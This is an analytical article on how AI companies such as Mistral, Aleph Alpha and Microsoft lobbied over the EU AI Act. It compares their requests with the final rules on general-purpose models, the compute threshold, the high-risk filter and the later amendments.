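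Open models do not always weaken the incumbents. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, so lighter rules for open models would have benefited one of the world's largest technology companies. Open models also raise a safety objection, because users who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Independent researchers can find faults in open models that a company might miss or conceal, but they can do little about the copies already in use.

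Despite these objections, there is still a good case for exempting small, non-commercial projects, which lack the staff and income to run a quality management system. The case is much weaker for a company with €105 million.

### The dispute over Cédric O

When O left the government, France's ethics authority for public officials, the HATVP, barred him from lobbying his former colleagues or owning shares in technology companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. He nevertheless became a shareholder in Mistral through his consulting firm. His shares reportedly earned him €23 million, presumably on paper, since Mistral was a private company. The group does not explain how he could hold the shares under these restrictions or identify any contact that broke the lobbying ban. It notes that O and Mensch both sat on the generative AI committee set up by Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne, who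 had been a minister while O was in the government. Advising her at her invitation may not count as lobbying, but it gave O, an adviser to Mistral, the kind of access the ban was supposed to prevent.

During government questions in the French Senate, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the AI Act, PYMNTS reported. The government denied that Mistral's interests had determined its policy. France's record gives the denial some support, because the country had already favoured a light approach to general-purpose AI in 2022, before Mistral existed. But in 2022 it still proposed some duties, whereas in November 2023 it opposed any binding rules for foundation models.

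O defended himself under oath on 13 May 2026, a day after Mensch appeared before the same inquiry. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) records that the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested O's views had changed between his time in government and his time at Mistral. O replied that they had not changed "d'un iota" (by one iota) and offered to send her quotations. He said the provisions he objected to had entered the text only in September 2023, and that ChatGPT had not existed when he was a minister.

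His statements from the time do not support this. In 2022, while still in office, he told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation" of AI and that he would accept different rules in Europe and the United States as a result. A year later he initiated a letter warning that such a difference would do harm. His dates also conflict with the letter, which attacked the rules for foundation models in June 2023, three months before he says the problem arose. Discussion of a threshold based on training compute, his main target at the hearing, did begin that autumn.

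O has been more consistent about what the law should regulate. He told the inquiry that it should regulate uses of AI and not the technology, and he compared the rules for powerful models to regulating hammers. He still favoured strict rules for risky uses, even in AI for children, the field in which his new company works, and he regretted that the EU was postponing some of these rules. His 2022 call for more regulation could have referred to such rules, which would reconcile it with his opposition to Article 28b but not with his later alarm about a gap between Europe and America.

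### Was Mistral a front for Microsoft?

In February 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest €15 million in Mistral and offer the start-up's models on its cloud servers. Mistral launched its most capable model at the same time but did not release the weights. The timing was awkward because Mistral had asked for lenient treatment as Europe's open alternative to Big Tech. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the negotiations had noticed Microsoft and Google lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

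That June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the investment talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied against the rules. This is likely but not certain, since Smith's phrase gives no starting date. Microsoft announced the investment about eleven weeks after the political deal on the Act, so the talks overlapped with the final negotiations only if they lasted roughly three months or more.

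Even a clear overlap would not make Mistral a front for Microsoft. O had been campaigning against the rules since June 2023, and Mistral had its own obvious interest in avoiding them. Mistral also opposed any regulation of foundation models, whereas in October Microsoft asked for rules that covered only the most capable ones, which would have spared Mistral and applied to OpenAI, Microsoft's closest partner. If Mistral had succeeded, Microsoft would have got more than it was asking for, which may explain why Microsoft felt able to lobby less. The two companies could have acted this way without an agreement, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

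Mensch told the inquiry in 2026 that companies need lobbyists to get new rules applied in their favour, and that US companies, which have far more lobbyists in Brussels, win. Corporate Europe Observatory would agree about the imbalance, though it wants to restrict lobbyists and Mensch wants fewer rules. The events of late 2023 do not fit his account very well, because Mistral, then a start-up with about 20 employees, had influence with the French government, which resisted the rules longer and more openly than Microsoft did.

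### The two companies in late 2026

Mistral has grown into the kind of company France had hoped for. In May 2026 Mensch said that it had 1,000 employees and expected to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. In September Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that Samsung and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund led the investment together. The EU therefore has a financial stake in a company that it also regulates.

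Aleph Alpha's lobbying had been meant to help it compete in building frontier models, but by July 2025 the company had turned to business services, including adapting other companies' models, *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported. Andrulis no longer holds a post there, though heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha* described him as still the largest shareholder. In *Byte by byte*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had predicted "European applications built on top of American foundation models", and Aleph Alpha's new business comes close to that. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reported that on 16 September 2026 Aleph Alpha agreed to merge into the Canadian AI company Cohere, which will keep its name and have headquarters in Toronto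 and Berlin. The merger still needed regulators' approval then.

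## How much of what the companies asked for ended up in the law?

The companies lost most of their arguments about foundation models. They did better on two other points. The law does not require developers to bring in outside experts, and it lets providers judge for themselves whether many systems are high-risk. The negotiators settled the main questions in December 2023, and the EU published the result as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models has two tiers, one fewer than the Spanish presidency had proposed.

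### Duties for every model

Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to regulators on request;
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
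- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

The final law requires much less of ordinary models than Parliament's Article 28b did. It doesn't apply that article's rules on biased data, foreseeable risks, testing, quality management and registration to them. However, the final law goes further than Parliament on copyright. It requires a summary of all training content for all general-purpose models, while Parliament's summary covered only copyrighted material and applied only to generative models. It also requires a copyright policy, which Parliament's text did not.

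Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not from the two on copyright. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it. A licence that rules out commercial use, like the one Aleph Alpha later chose, would probably not qualify. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, the law's upper tier. This is a sensible compromise between the arguments about cost and safety, since it spares small projects most of the paperwork but not companies that release very powerful models.

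### The upper tier and its threshold

Providers of systemic-risk models have four further duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against cyberattacks. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that the negotiators had deleted the fundamental rights checks and left "only a set of transparency rules" for models below the threshold. That is roughly right for those models, but providers of the most powerful models still have some duty to consider fundamental rights, because the definition of systemic risk includes harm to them.

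*Article 51* in the European Commission's edition presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in that tier because of its capabilities or impact. Training compute is often estimated as six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

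Take a model with 7 billion parameters, the size of Mistral's first release, and 2 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22

That is less than 1% of the threshold. To reach it, a model of this size would need almost 240 trillion tokens. It might even escape the chapter on general-purpose models altogether, because the guideline in the European Commission's *General FAQ* for counting as one is 10^23 operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens is a different matter:

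6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is well over the threshold and close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that the research group Epoch AI estimates for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta published that model's weights, but the open-source exemption does not apply to models this large.

Corporate Europe Observatory also wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, this was wrong. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra was already out and had used about 5 × 10^25 operations, so it would have passed the threshold even if the true figure were half that. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was probably above the threshold too. Mistral Large may also have been, at about 1.1 × 10^25, but that estimate is too rough to be sure. The campaigners could not easily have known this, since developers rarely publish how much compute they use.

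Epoch AI has since identified 33 models at or above the 10^25 threshold and another 22 that it could not rule out. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 must be higher. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the Commission to publish an official list and keep it up to date.

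The law requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so. If the threshold stays the same while compute gets cheaper, it covers more companies every year. The companies have since largely lost whatever they gained from the upper tier being nearly empty in early 2024.

### Requests and results

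The table compares the main requests with the law. Some requests matter far more than others, so the number of wins and losses means little.

| Request | Made by | Result | What the law contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules for models themselves | Microsoft in March 2023, Aleph Alpha, Mistral | Lost | Duties for all providers (Article 53) |
| Rules for only the most capable models | Microsoft in October 2023 | Partly won | Duties to manage risk only in the upper tier (Article 55), but documentation and copyright duties below it (Article 53) |
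| No upper tier | Google | Lost | A tier for systemic-risk models (Articles 51 and 55) |
| No outside experts | Microsoft | Won | No duty to use them (Article 55) |
| No copyright disclosure | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Lost | A public summary of training content and a copyright policy (Article 53) |
| No environmental reporting | Google and Meta; Microsoft wanted to limit it to energy | Partly won | Energy consumption only (Article 53 and Annex XI) |
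| No disclosure for text chatbots | Google, Microsoft | Lost | Chatbots must identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious (Article 50) |
| Self-assessment of high risk | Microsoft and many other companies | Won | Allowed, except for systems that profile people (Article 6) |

The companies had a limited win on outside experts. Article 55 does not specify who must test a model, and the European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing". Parliament's text had not clearly required outside experts either. Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a company cannot keep all checking in-house if the regulator objects.

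Microsoft got almost exactly the narrower environmental requirement it had asked for. The only environmental information required by Annex XI, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is the model's "known or estimated energy consumption", so water use and other effects are left out. The figure is part of the technical documentation, which goes to regulators, not the public, and open-source developers below the upper tier don't have to supply it. In May 2026 the Commission was still consulting on how to measure energy use, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

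The law did not exempt text from the duty to identify a chatbot. The rule in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act Transparency obligations for providers and deployers* covers any system that interacts directly with people. The duty to label AI-generated content also mostly applies to text. Providers must mark generated text in a machine-readable way, as they must with images, audio and video. The duty to tell readers openly that content is AI-generated is narrower for text, covering only text that informs the public on matters of public interest and that no human has reviewed.

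The table omits another Microsoft success. The company had asked for an exemption for models that a developer does not place on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

### The high-risk filter

The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every AI system in a listed area as high-risk. Parliament's draft had eight such areas, including schools, workplaces, policing, migration and the courts. Companies complained that this covered harmless products. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Uber had told the Commission it was "problematic" to classify all AI used in employment as high-risk without a case-by-case assessment. Snap objected to biometric categorisation being on the list, and Spotify was worried about the categories in general.

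The complaint had some merit. An employer may use AI to put CVs into a standard format or to decide whom to interview, and only the second use is likely to keep anyone from getting a job. Both Parliament and the Council had accepted the point before the trilogues began. The Council's position exempted systems whose output played only a minor part in a decision. Parliament's position let a provider notify the authorities that its system posed no significant risk, and gave the authorities three months to object.

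Microsoft welcomed Parliament's approach but objected to the notification requirement. It argued that the authorities lacked the staff to handle the notices, and that companies should assess their systems internally and show the assessment to the authorities only on request. The Commission then suggested a compromise during the trilogues. A system in a listed area would be exempt from the high-risk rules if it met any of three conditions, and the provider would decide whether it met them, using Commission guidelines.

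More than a hundred civil society organisations called this a "dangerous loophole" because it let companies decide whether the law applied to them. In a legal opinion that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, Parliament's own lawyers wrote that the compromise "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems were high-risk, and that this seemed to conflict with the Act's general aim. The negotiators made some adjustments but agreed on the filter in principle in late October 2023.

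The adopted version is in *Article 6* of the European Commission's edition. A system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

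A system that profiles people is always high-risk. This rule covers many of the cases that worried the critics, because software that ranks job applicants or scores people for benefits normally evaluates them individually. It also means Uber may have gained little, since assigning work according to drivers' behaviour would probably count as profiling.

The lawyers' objection still applies to everything else. The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, but no authority has to approve the decision first. A national authority can demand the documentation, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Whether that is enough depends on the authorities having the staff to check, and Microsoft had argued that they did not.

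Corporate Europe Observatory called the filter a "major win for Big Tech". It was certainly a win for industry, but the group names Uber, Snap and Spotify as the companies that objected to the categories, and the filter benefits any firm that sells simple software to employers or schools.

### Lobbying or industrial policy?

The closest match between a company's request and the law concerns the filter. Article 6 requires providers to hand over their assessment on request, much as Microsoft had proposed. But a match does not show that the request caused the result. Officials could have realized on their own that regulators would struggle with thousands of notifications, and the law also added a public register that Microsoft had not asked for.

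Lobbying may have had an effect even where a request failed. Google did not stop the upper tier, but Article 55 does not include the independent audits that negotiators were considering for that tier in October 2023. Google's opposition may have helped to remove them, but showing this would require successive dated drafts or an official willing to explain why the audits were dropped.

In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory and its partners said that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, acting through France and Germany, were mostly responsible for weakening the model rules. The main alternative explanation is that the two governments were pursuing industrial policy and would have resisted strict rules anyway. At the October 2023 meeting with industry, Habeck said that Europe's competitiveness "depends crucially on whether we succeed in developing AI in Europe". A few days after the deal, Macron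 warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. France had also favoured light rules before Mistral existed.

Later events support this explanation. France and Germany were pushing to raise the compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025. By then Germany had a new chancellor and Aleph Alpha had given up building frontier models. The German position had outlasted both the government that Aleph Alpha lobbied and the business plan it lobbied for. (Not everyone who wants a different threshold is protecting an industry. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers, also supports revising it, along with a way for companies to contest their classification.)

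Industrial policy and lobbying are compatible explanations, however. A minister who wants a national AI industry still has to find out which rules would hurt it, and the obvious people to ask are the companies' founders. Industrial policy explains well why France and Germany were receptive to lobbying, and the lobbying may explain why they settled on the position that the law should regulate applications and not models. Aleph Alpha had put that position to German ministers in those terms.

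Accounts from people close to the talks don't settle how much lobbying influenced the law. Van Sparrentak described what lobbyists asked for but didn't explain why anyone gave way. The people who spoke to Bertuzzi remembered US companies lobbying less towards the end, which makes it harder to attribute the final compromise to Big Tech but doesn't rule out earlier influence.

Copyright fits neither explanation well. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the summary of training data, and Mistral did not want to disclose business secrets, so Big Tech and Europe's national champion were on the same side and still lost. Parliament had included the summary in its position, and publishers, authors and musicians were lobbying for it. The companies seem to have done worst where they faced another organised industry.

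### From the Code of Practice to the 2026 amendments

The Act leaves much of the detail to later documents. For models, the most important is the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission, but Meta refused. The Code does not give companies a legal presumption that they comply. Only official technical standards can do that, and according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had not requested any for models by October 2026.

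Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed in April 2025 that the companies had weakened the Code too, because model developers had separate workshops with the experts drafting it. The Commission denied this. The complaint about access deserves to be taken seriously, but the groups again judged the outcome before the final text existed. That text commits signatories to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Microsoft had wanted references to such experts removed from the law, and the Code brought back a version of the idea.

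The duties for models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

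The high-risk rules have fared worse. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The official reason is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The European standards bodies had indeed missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published their first standard for the high-risk rules only in October 2026.

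Corporate Europe Observatory blames industry lobbying for these amendments as well. It had warned in *Byte by byte* that large companies dominate the standards committees, and one anonymous participant described firms as paying "to buy the votes". If that is accurate, the companies had considerable influence over the standards, but it does not show that they caused the delay. The amendments also tightened the law by banning AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

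The filter nearly changed in the way Microsoft had wanted in 2023. The Commission's proposal for the amendments would have abolished the duty to register systems that providers had themselves exempted, leaving only an internal assessment that authorities could request. Parliament and the Council kept the register but reduced the information providers must enter.
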